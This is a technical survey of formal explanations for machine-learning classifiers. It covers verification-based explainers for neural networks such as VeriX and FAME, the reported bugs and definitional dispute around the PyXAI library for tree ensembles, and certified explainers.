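The distance ‖x − v‖ is usually the largest change in any single feature. With ε = 0.1, all free features may change at once, each by up to 0.1. A distance-restricted AXp is a set of features that, when fixed, guarantees the same prediction for every input within distance ε, and from which no feature can be dropped. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines distance-restricted CXps in the same way and proves that the hitting-set duality still holds. Ordinary AXps are the special case in which ε is large enough to include every input.

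The small network shows how much the answer depends on ε. It predicts "yes" exactly when 7x₁ − 5x₂ − 5 is positive, and this expression equals 2 at (1,0). Lowering x₁ by ε reduces it by 7ε, and raising x₂ by ε reduces it by 5ε. The prediction stays "yes" as long as the reductions from the free features add up to less than 2.

| ε | Possible reduction from x₁ | Possible reduction from x₂ | AXps within ε |
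|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | ∅ |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | {1} and {2} |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | {1} |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | {1,2} |

A set that is sufficient at one distance is also sufficient at every smaller distance, because fewer inputs remain to be checked, but it may no longer be minimal. At ε = 0.1, for example, even the empty set is sufficient. A sufficient set may stop being sufficient at a larger distance, as {2} does when ε increases from 0.2 to 0.3.

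### Each check is a robustness query

An adversarial example is an input very close to a given one that the network assigns to a different class. Testing a candidate X means searching for an adversarial example within ε that changes only the features outside X. If X is empty, this is the standard question of whether the network is robust at this input. Researchers have been developing programs that verify robustness for years, and these programs can therefore check explanations with little change.

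A small distance also makes each query easier, because many units stay on or stay off for every input within it. Within 0.1 of (1,0), the first unit's sum is at least 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.7, so that unit is always on. The second unit is also always on, so the solver doesn't have to search over activation patterns.

If no adversarial example exists within ε, the only AXp is the empty set, so the user has to choose a larger distance to learn anything about individual features.

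The remaining problem is the number of queries. The deletion algorithm makes 784 checks for an MNIST image and 1,024 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. In a network with ten classes, each check may require separate queries for up to nine rival classes. If each check took five minutes, explaining one MNIST image would take about 65 hours.

### VeriX and the order of the pixels

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) ran the deletion algorithm with Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks. They credit La Malfa and colleagues (2021) with introducing distance limits for explanations of language models, and extended the idea to continuous changes in images. Their program, also called VeriX, sets each pixel in turn to zero, or inverts it, and measures how much the network's confidence drops. It then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first.

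With ε = 5%, the average MNIST explanation had 181 pixels and took 175 seconds in this order, compared with 294 pixels and 157 seconds in a random order. On GTSRB, a set of photographs of traffic signs, the distance was only 0.5%. Explanations there averaged 357 pixels in this order and 384 in a random order, and took about 14 minutes.

Every pixel in an explanation comes with the counterexample that prevented its removal. Wu and colleagues could therefore mark which pixels in an image of a 1 rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2. Many of the pixels in the MNIST explanations were in the black background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a different digit.

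The method also works for networks that output a number, as long as the user sets the largest acceptable change in the output. Wu and colleagues tested it on a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway using images from a camera on its wing. The explanations contained the painted lines but also some empty tarmac, apparently because the network has to detect where there is no centreline.

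Exact checks become slow on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. With ε = 3%, a check took on average about half a second on MNIST and 1.6 seconds on GTSRB. A complete explanation took 83 minutes on MNIST and 3.6 hours on GTSRB.

If a check reaches its limit of 300 seconds, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may contain redundant pixels. The same is true if an incomplete verifier replaces the exact one. DeepPoly, for example, calculates bounds on the output of each unit without searching through activation patterns. When the bounds are too wide to prove that a pixel can be freed, VeriX keeps it. On MNIST, using DeepPoly increased the average size of an explanation from 181 to 331 pixels and reduced the time from 175 to 106 seconds.

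In return, VeriX could handle far larger networks. It took 31 minutes per image to explain the predictions of an MNIST network with 50,960 ReLU units, and 2.4 hours for a traffic-sign network with 106,416 units.

### Fewer and cheaper queries

Later methods avoid testing the pixels one by one. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which tries to free half of the remaining pixels with one query. If that fails, it splits that half and tries a smaller group. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) report in *FAME* that this search gives the same result as removing the pixels one at a time, with fewer solver calls. VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, which takes longer but may find a smaller explanation.

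Another option is to run the queries for counterexamples in parallel, as *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) does according to Boumazouza and colleagues. If freeing one more pixel allows a counterexample, that pixel must stay fixed however many others the program frees later, so the program can add all such pixels to the explanation together. It cannot free pixels together in this way. In the small network at ε = 0.2, for example, freeing either feature alone cannot change the prediction, but freeing both can. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) extends the algorithms to list distance-restricted AXps and CXps, find the smallest CXps, and compute importance scores from the lists.

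*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the individual queries by applying abstraction refinement to the network. The program first explains a reduced network, built so that any sufficient explanation for it is also sufficient for the original. This explanation may be longer than necessary, so the program gradually restores detail to the network and shrinks the explanation. A user can stop at any stage and still have a sufficient explanation. The paper reports much smaller explanations and shorter running times than those of earlier verification-based methods.

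### Freeing pixels on a budget

FAME uses bounds to free many pixels with a single calculation. For each class other than the predicted one, it computes a linear upper bound on that class's score minus the predicted class's score. From this bound, it gets the most that changing each pixel could add to the difference. FAME can free a group of pixels together if, for every other class, these maximum increases add up to no more than the gap between the predicted class's score and that class's score at the instance.

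In the small network, the budget is 2, and at ε = 0.2 freeing feature 1 uses 1.4 of it and freeing feature 2 uses 1.0. FAME's greedy method starts with the feature that uses the least, so it frees feature 2. Freeing feature 1 as well would exceed the budget, so the explanation is {1}. With more than two classes, finding the largest group of pixels to free is an NP-hard knapsack problem. The greedy method came within nine features of the best solution on average and was about 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact solver in the first round.

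The bounds have to be reasonably tight for this to work. If the calculation lets every pixel vary at once, the bounds may not rule out a rival class even at the instance itself, which leaves no budget. FAME therefore calculates the bounds assuming that at most m pixels change, and frees at most m. It then recalculates them, letting the freed pixels and at most m others vary, and repeats the process until it can free no more. Finally, it tries to free the remaining pixels one at a time.

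The resulting explanation is minimal only relative to the bounds, since bounds that are too loose can leave unnecessary pixels in it. To get an exactly minimal explanation, FAME first runs quick adversarial attacks to identify pixels that have to stay, then passes the undecided ones to VeriX+. The table compares the averages, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. "FC" means a fully connected network and "CNN" a convolutional one.

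| Network | VeriX+ features | VeriX+ seconds | FAME bounds, features | FAME bounds, seconds | FAME with VeriX+, features | FAME with VeriX+, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST FC | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
| MNIST CNN | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB FC | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB CNN | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138.1 |

Using only the bounds was up to 25 times as fast as VeriX+. The exact step then removed fewer than nine features on average, so on these networks the bounds came close to a minimal explanation, meaning one with no redundant features. The bounds could also give a shorter explanation than VeriX+, because a minimal explanation is not always the smallest.

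Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but on the fully connected GTSRB network its explanations were larger. The average explanation for that network also grew from 243 features after the first round to 333 after the later rounds, although those rounds can only free more features. The paper doesn't explain the increase.

The fully connected networks in the paper have only 20 ReLU units, as many as the largest networks in the 2019 experiments, although the paper describes its networks as medium- to large-scale. The newer networks do distinguish ten classes instead of two and have two hidden layers instead of one. Still, these tests show the advantage of better algorithms more clearly than they show that exact methods can handle larger networks.

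The hardest test was ResNet-2B, a network that classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. It has two residual blocks, in which some connections skip layers. VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory on this network. With ε = 2/255, FAME freed an average of six of the 1,024 pixels in the first round and 476 after repeated rounds, which took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU.

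That leaves 548 pixels in the explanation, more than half of the image. But the paper reports that the full procedure frees an average of only 241 pixels, even though its last step can only add to the pixels already freed. That would leave 783 pixels in the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. They may be the first for a network with residual connections, but VeriX had already used incomplete checks to explain a network with many more units.

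| Method | Network | ε | Time per image | Is minimality guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, with CPLEX | up to 20 units, two digits | no limit | 53 seconds | yes |
| Wu and colleagues, with Marabou | convolutional, traffic signs | 3% | 3.6 hours | only if every check finishes |
| Wu and colleagues, with DeepPoly | 106,416 units, traffic signs | 3% | 2.4 hours | no |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, with repeated bounds | ResNet-2B, photographs | 0.8% | 32 minutes | no |

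The machines differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. Limiting the distance made it possible to explain convolutional networks with exact checks, but the largest networks also required giving up exact minimality.

### What the distance leaves out

A distance-restricted explanation is guaranteed to hold only for inputs within ε of the original. Another photograph of the same traffic sign, taken from a different angle or in different light, can easily differ by more than 0.5% in many pixels. The limit therefore excludes nearly all other real images, along with many impossible ones.

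The VeriX paper reports that only 37 of 100 Anchor explanations on MNIST, and 15 of 100 on GTSRB, remained valid under 1,000 perturbations, while its table lists VeriX at 100%. Wu and colleagues tested Anchor by combining each explanation with other images from the dataset, which can change pixels by far more than ε. The VeriX figure covers only changes within ε, so the two results are not comparable.

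An explanation with a small distance ε can also leave out a feature that matters. Wu and colleagues suggest that VeriX could expose bias in a model for diagnosing skin diseases by including skin tone in the explanation. But if only a large change in skin tone alters the diagnosis, an explanation with a small ε may not include skin tone.

Explanations tend to get longer as the distance ε increases. In a VeriX example with an image of a 0, the explanation needs no pixels at ε = 1%, and the number rises as ε increases to 100%. The FAME paper states that explanation size is inversely related to ε, but the reason it gives supports the opposite, because it says that larger distances loosen the bounds and looser bounds leave more pixels in the explanation.

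At a distance of 100%, a free pixel may take any value, so the explanation effectively has no distance limit. The network recognises all ten digits. This result may be a counterexample to Marques-Silva's remark about the lack of progress, but it covers only one image, and any check that timed out would have left redundant pixels in the explanation.

Wu and colleagues coloured each pixel of the 0 according to the largest distance ε at which it could still be freed. The resulting map shows the shape of the digit and which pixels the explanation would also have to include if the guarantee had to cover larger changes.

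## Errors found in the formal explainer PyXAI

PyXAI is a Python library that computes formal explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In November 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, which found incorrect and redundant explanations in PyXAI's output. The library's developers fixed one bug and rejected most of the other findings, mainly because they define an explanation differently.

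### What PyXAI promises

Audemard and colleagues develop PyXAI at CRIL, a computer science laboratory of the University of Artois and the French research organisation CNRS. In their 2024 paper, they promise "faithful" explanations, which reflect the exact behaviour of the model, and say that PyXAI is intended for high-risk applications.

The library offers several kinds of abductive explanation. A "sufficient reason", like an AXp, has no redundant parts. For random forests, the library also offers the "majoritary reason", which PyXAI's *Majoritary Reasons* defines as a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the votes of a majority of the trees. It takes only polynomial time to compute but can have redundant parts.

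Suppose a forest has three trees. The first votes for class 1 if x₁ = 1, the second if x₁ = 0, and the third if x₂ = 1. One of the first two trees always votes for class 1, so x₂ = 1 is enough to guarantee that class. But x₂ = 1 guarantees only the third tree's vote, so the majoritary reason for the instance (1,1) also includes x₁ = 1. Anyone who tests PyXAI has to know which kind of explanation it was set to compute, because a condition that isn't needed to guarantee the class is a bug only in a sufficient reason.

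PyXAI also has a function for checking an explanation, which by default tries 50 random samples that agree with it. If 1% of the agreeing samples get a different prediction, 50 samples miss all of them about 60% of the time, so finding rare exceptions reliably requires a solver.

### How to check an explainer

The study checks PyXAI's explanations of random forests and boosted trees against the standard definitions. It separates insufficient abductive explanations from those that are sufficient but redundant, and sorts contrastive explanations similarly.

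A second explainer can run its usual checks for sufficiency and minimality on the reported features without information about how the first one works. If it finds a counterexample to sufficiency, anyone can confirm it with the original model, without trusting the second explainer. A finding that some features are redundant is harder to confirm, because it depends on a proof that the remaining features have no counterexample.

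### A tie counted the wrong way

The developers replied on PyXAI's website, in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They discuss three examples and concede the first. In random forests with two classes, PyXAI misapplied its tie-breaking rule when equal numbers of trees voted for each class, which made some of its explanations wrong.

The loan model can show how this happens. Written as a forest, it has four trees with one test each. Two trees vote to approve applicants with a steady income, the third approves those with a guarantor and the fourth those with collateral. A tie means refusal. The forest then approves exactly when x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) holds, as before. Now suppose that the explainer's encoding treats a tie as an approval:

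| Applicant | Votes to approve | Forest | Faulty encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 4 | approve | approve |
| (1,1,0) | 3 | approve | approve |
| (1,0,0) | 2 | refuse | approve |
| (0,1,1) | 2 | refuse | approve |
| (0,1,0) | 1 | refuse | refuse |

To explain the approval of (1,1,1), the deletion algorithm first tries to remove feature 1. A guarantor and collateral provide two votes, which the faulty encoding counts as an approval, so the solver finds no counterexample and the algorithm removes the feature. It then tries to remove features 2 and 3 in turn, but keeps both because the solver finds the counterexamples (0,0,1) and (0,1,0). It therefore returns {2,3}. This explanation is false because the forest refuses (0,1,1).

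The forest does refuse both applicants returned as counterexamples along the way, so running them through the forest would not expose the error. The solver never returns the applicant who would expose it.

For refusals, the same bug makes explanations too long. The forest refuses everyone without a steady income, so {1} is sufficient for the refusal of (0,1,0). But the faulty encoding treats (0,1,1) as an approval, so the algorithm rejects {1} and has to add the lack of collateral to the explanation.

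The PyXAI team writes that incorrect explanations of this kind do not look frequent in the study's results and would probably be rarer with more trees. This is plausible because an exact tie becomes less likely as the number of possible vote counts grows. Ties cannot occur with two classes and an odd number of trees. But the deletion algorithm removes features for as long as the prediction holds, which pushes the worst case towards a tie. The share of tied inputs in a dataset would therefore understate the problem. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list the corrections under version 1.1.1 and credit the study.

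### Features or conditions

The team's main objection concerns the explanations that the study classes as redundant, which were far more numerous. The study treats an explanation as a set of features fixed at the instance's values, whereas PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions that the trees test, such as "age > 5".

The reply illustrates the difference with a forest that decides whether a patient can receive a medication. A is the patient's age, and B is 1 if the patient has had a certain vaccine. The forest says yes if:

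((A > 5) ∧ ¬(A > 30)) ∨ ((A > 5) ∧ ¬B)

The patient is 25 and unvaccinated. An age of 25 is enough for a yes whatever B is, but B = 0 alone is not, because the forest predicts no for a three-year-old. Therefore, {A} is the only AXp under the study's definition.

In terms of conditions, the formula has the same structure as the loan model. "A > 5" plays the part of the steady income, and "A ≤ 30" and "B = 0" play the parts of the guarantor and the collateral. There are again two abductive and two contrastive explanations:

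| Kind | Study's definition | PyXAI's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {A} | A > 5 and A ≤ 30 |
| Abductive | – | A > 5 and B = 0 |
| Contrastive | {A} | change A to 5 or less |
| Contrastive | – | change A to more than 30 and B to 1 |

Under the study's definition, the second abductive explanation is redundant because it uses both features when one is enough. But neither of its conditions can be dropped, and it covers unvaccinated patients aged 40, whom "A = 25" does not cover. The PyXAI team argues that such general explanations help to find errors in a model. A doctor who knows that children should not get the medication would immediately notice the problem in a rule that starts at age five, but would see nothing wrong with "A = 25".

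The team also points out that the study's researchers value generality in their own work, including *Delivering Inflated Explanations*. The example supports this point more strongly than the team claims. Widening "A = 25" as far as possible gives "A > 5 and A ≤ 30". If ages run from 0 to 100, this covers 25% of the feature space, while "A > 5 and B = 0" covers 47.5%. The 2025 method for finding most general explanations, which three of the study's four researchers helped develop, would therefore choose "A > 5 and B = 0", the explanation that the study's definition rejects.

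*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) also criticizes the standard definition of an abductive explanation (AXp). It shows that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant AXps, and it discards these by comparing their coverage, the set of instances each one explains. PyXAI now offers a similar "coverage reason", an abductive explanation that is as general as possible given the logical connections between the conditions.

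Still, it was reasonable to expect explanations in terms of features. *Sufficient Reasons*, a page of PyXAI's documentation, defines an abductive explanation as a subset of the instance's "characteristics" shared only by instances with the same prediction. Its example begins with A₁ = 4, a feature value. A user who reads that page could easily expect what the study tested for. The large number of redundant explanations is therefore weak evidence of faulty code, but it shows that the documentation could mislead users about what PyXAI returns.

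### Contrastive explanations that no input satisfies

The other two examples are contrastive explanations, one of a random forest and one of boosted trees. The study reports that PyXAI returned {1} in both cases, although changing feature 1 cannot change the prediction. The PyXAI team answers that PyXAI doesn't produce these explanations when it uses the domain theory, a set of clauses stating how conditions on the same feature are connected. The team doesn't concede a bug or rely on its different definition for these two examples.

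A forest with three trees shows why these clauses matter. The first tree votes to approve a loan if income is at most 30, the second if income is above 20, and the third if the applicant has savings. An applicant with an income of 15 and some savings gets two votes out of three. Every income satisfies at least one of the first two conditions, so an applicant with savings always gets the loan, and the only CXp is {savings}.

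If the solver treats the conditions as independent variables, it can make "income > 30" true and "income > 20" false, although no income satisfies this combination. Only the savings tree then votes to approve, and the solver reports that a change in income would lead to a refusal. The clause (income > 30) → (income > 20) rules out this assignment.

Without the theory, an abductive explanation is still sufficient but may contain redundant conditions. In the example, savings alone would fail the check, so the explanation would also include "income ≤ 30". A contrastive explanation is more vulnerable because a single impossible input can make it false.

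For the random forest in the study, the team reports that PyXAI with the theory correctly returns a condition on feature 7 instead. For the boosted trees, the team states only that the wrong explanation disappears. The team has published a program for each of the three examples so others can repeat the tests.

This answer shows that PyXAI can avoid the errors, but only if the user knows about the theory. The 2024 paper describes the theory as an option that prevents impossible contrastive explanations, but the paper's sample program computes a contrastive explanation without specifying a theory. Since PyXAI is presented as giving faithful explanations, it would be safer for the library to apply the constraints on numerical features automatically.

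### Rival tools

The researchers who conducted the study have an interest in its results, since they build competing explainers. Ignatiev maintains XReason, which uses MaxSAT to explain boosted trees and forests with weighted votes, and Izza maintains RFxpl, which explains majority-vote forests. PyXAI's developers have an interest too. Their 2024 paper mentions XReason but describes PyXAI as the only library dedicated to tree-based models.

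In their 2026 study of tree ensembles, Izza and colleagues, who include the validation study's four authors, left PyXAI out of their speed comparison. They cite the validation study as evidence that PyXAI may return incorrect or redundant explanations, and add that PyXAI does not support forests with weighted votes. The first reason is hard to reconcile with their decision to include Anchor to compare its speed, even though its explanations have no guarantee at all. The second applies to only one of their three types of model. Because PyXAI was left out, the paper does not show whether it is faster or slower than their own tools.

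### Where a verified answer can still be wrong

The dispute over PyXAI involves several kinds of error, but not a bug in the SAT solver. Solvers can have bugs too, and a good remedy is the proof that many of them can write whenever they report that a formula is unsatisfiable. The proof lists the clauses that the solver derived, ending with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

A separate program checks each derived clause in turn. It assumes that every literal in the clause is false and works out what the clauses already accepted then force. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause is correct. The checker is much simpler than the solver, so it is easier to get right. Boosted trees require a more elaborate proof because a MaxSAT solver's result includes a bound on a weighted sum, which the proof must also justify.

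A satisfiable result needs no proof, and running the model on the counterexample tests the encoding. If the model doesn't change its prediction, the formula and the model disagree. An unsatisfiable result provides no counterexample, so the encoding goes untested. With the faulty tie rule, a refusal in the four-tree forest requires ¬x₁, so the candidate {1} contradicts it immediately. Any checker would accept this valid proof, even though the forest refuses (1,0,0), where x₁ is true.

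Changes in another program can also cause encoding errors. XGBoost adds an initial value, the base score, to the sum of the trees' outputs, and newer versions store this value differently. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, this caused incorrect predictions and explanations until version 2.0.0. With two classes, a base score of 0.2 adds ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, to the sum. If the trees' outputs add up to 1, the total is negative and the model predicts class 0, but an encoding that omits the base score predicts class 1.

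Random forests imported from scikit-learn raise a similar problem. PyXAI counts the trees' votes, whereas scikit-learn averages their probabilities, so PyXAI's explanations hold for the majority-vote version of the forest. Izza and colleagues avoided the mismatch by changing scikit-learn's prediction rule to majority vote before training their forests.

Their own paper makes a mistake in counting votes. To check fairness with two classes and M trees, they look for one input with at least ⌊M/2⌋ votes for the first class and another with at least ⌊M/2⌋ + 1 votes for the second, where ⌊M/2⌋ is half of M rounded down. These thresholds are correct for 100 trees, with ties going to the first class. But for three trees, the thresholds are one and two, so a single input with one vote for the first class and two for the second meets both. The formula could therefore report unfair treatment where there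 is none. Their experiments used 100 trees, so the mistake does not affect the results.

A proof covers only the step from the clauses to the answer "unsatisfiable", and none of the errors reported in PyXAI occurred in that step. It does not show that the formula matches the model, and the two sometimes differ by design, as when Hu and colleagues rounded the weights for their rule ensembles. A proof also cannot settle which definition of an explanation is right.

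### A certified explainer

Marques-Silva argued in 2024 that trustworthy explanations require certified results as well as rigorous definitions and algorithms. In his 2026 talk, he added that formal guarantees matter only if the explainers can be checked for bugs.

In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (2023), Aurélie Hurault and Marques-Silva used Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the algorithms for explaining monotone classifiers are correct. They then extracted a working explainer from the proofs. Their theorem covers every explanation the algorithms can produce, whereas a solver's proof certifies only one answer.

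Monotone classifiers suit this approach because two runs of the model replace the solver and the encoding. The first run sets the free features to their lowest values, and the second sets them to their highest. For the candidate {1,2} in the loan model, the check runs (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). Both get the loan, so the candidate is a valid explanation. For {2,3}, it runs (0,1,1) and (1,1,1), and the first is refused, so the candidate fails. Because the check queries the model itself, a misunderstood tie rule cannot cause an error.

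The theorem assumes that the classifier is monotone. The model (¬x₁) ∨ x₂ is not monotone, since it outputs 1 for (0,0) but 0 for (1,0). With both features free, the explainer would run the model on (0,0) and (1,1), get 1 both times, and wrongly accept the empty set as sufficient. Someone still has to show separately that the classifier is monotone before relying on the certified program.
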